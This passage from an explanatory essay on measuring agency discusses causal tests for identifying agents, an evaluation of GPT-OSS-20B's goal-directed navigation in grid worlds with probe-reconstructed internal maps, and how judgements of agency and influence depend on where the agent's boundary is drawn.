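They also criticise the test of Kenton and colleagues, although MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers. To use the test, someone must decide which variables are mechanisms. The same mouse can be represented in a causal graph with or without mechanism variables, and the test identifies an agent only when the graph includes them.

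### A language model looking for the exit

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examined how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, moves through grid worlds. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids had five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities, from open floor to a maze. Each combination of size and density had ten grids, and the model ran ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs. Every move into an open cell succeeded, so wrong moves didn't come from a lack of control.

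All the model's moves were optimal in open grids, but 66.6% were optimal in mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was following the structure of the task rather than a preference for certain directions.

The most revealing tests used a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless. The model usually adapted, even though its weights were frozen, but it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. This resembles the test of Kenton and colleagues, since removing the door changes what picking up the key achieves.

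In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, slightly less often than in a matching grid without a key, where it reached the goal in 75.5%.

A wrong move might also be the right move for an agent with a mistaken idea of where things are. To investigate this, the researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. They then checked the model's moves against both the real grid and the reconstructed one:

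| Grid size | Moves that are best on the real grid | Moves that are best on the reconstructed map | Wrong moves that are best on the reconstructed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map were correct. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the wrong moves could fit the map by luck, because on an open floor two of the four moves often lead towards the goal. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did. The researchers suggest this is because they reduced a blurred map to a single position each for the agent and the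 goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also makes a match easier.

Reconstructing maps from the model's activity doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose its moves, and altering the activity didn't establish this either. The model's choices didn't change when the researchers altered one layer at a time at the positions they had used to build the maps. Its choices did change when they altered all layers at once at certain other positions in the text.

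### Where the agent ends

All these verdicts depend on what we count as the agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that we can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, which consists of four choices:

- **The boundary:** what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its environment. A person's stick could be part of either.
- **The causal variables:** what we use to decide whether the system is the source of its actions. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over "acts" only if we leave out the ball.
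- **The goal:** which goals count as meaningful. We could credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, or a broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees with wanting 20 degrees.
- **Adaptation:** which changes in behaviour count. A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, but it always responds in the same way to the same input.

The last choice made the frozen policies hard to classify. Kenton and colleagues also accept that their results depend on which variables the model includes. If we leave out the mouse's choice and record only its position, the test labels the position as the decision. If we leave out the cheese, the test labels the position as the utility.

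What counts as an agent also depends on how detailed the model of the system is. In actor-critic, a common training method, one component chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains one.

In the corridor, we can change an agent's influence on the block just by moving the boundary:

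| What we count as the agent | What the experimenter forces | Influence on the block |
|---|---|---|
| The pusher | The pusher's move | 1 bit |
| The pusher and its block | – | The block is no longer in the environment |
| The forecaster | The forecaster's move | 0 bits |
| The forecaster and the light | The light | 1 bit |
| The follower | The follower's move | 0 bits |
| The follower and the coin that moves the block | The coin | 1 bit |

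Some measures are more sensitive than others to where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. Suppose we put the pusher's coin outside the agent and let the pusher see it before each move. The pusher's influence under intervention stays the same, but the directed information from its actions to its observations falls to zero once the coin is included in those observations, as it did for the agent that pushed the block the way the light pointed.

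This makes statements about influence relative, but not arbitrary. Two observers who draw the forecaster's boundary differently can still agree on the result of every experiment and disagree only about whether the light is part of the agent. Measuring influence also requires only two of the four choices, the boundary and the variables, whereas identifying agency also requires deciding what counts as a goal and as adaptation.

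The idea would be harder to defend if every boundary were equally good, because we could then credit any system with influence over anything by drawing its boundary to include the real cause. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* leaves open how to choose a frame, although it suggests preferring frames that help us predict or explain what a system does. Barandiaran and colleagues want the system to define its own boundary, which avoids the problem for living cells but excludes most machines.

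An experiment can rule out some of the worst choices of what to include in a system, if we care only about influence. Suppose we start with a system of the forecaster and the light. When we remove the forecaster, the block still follows the light exactly as before. The forecaster contributes nothing to the system's influence, so we have no reason to include it. But if we remove the pusher and leave only its coin, the block stops moving, so the pusher does contribute.
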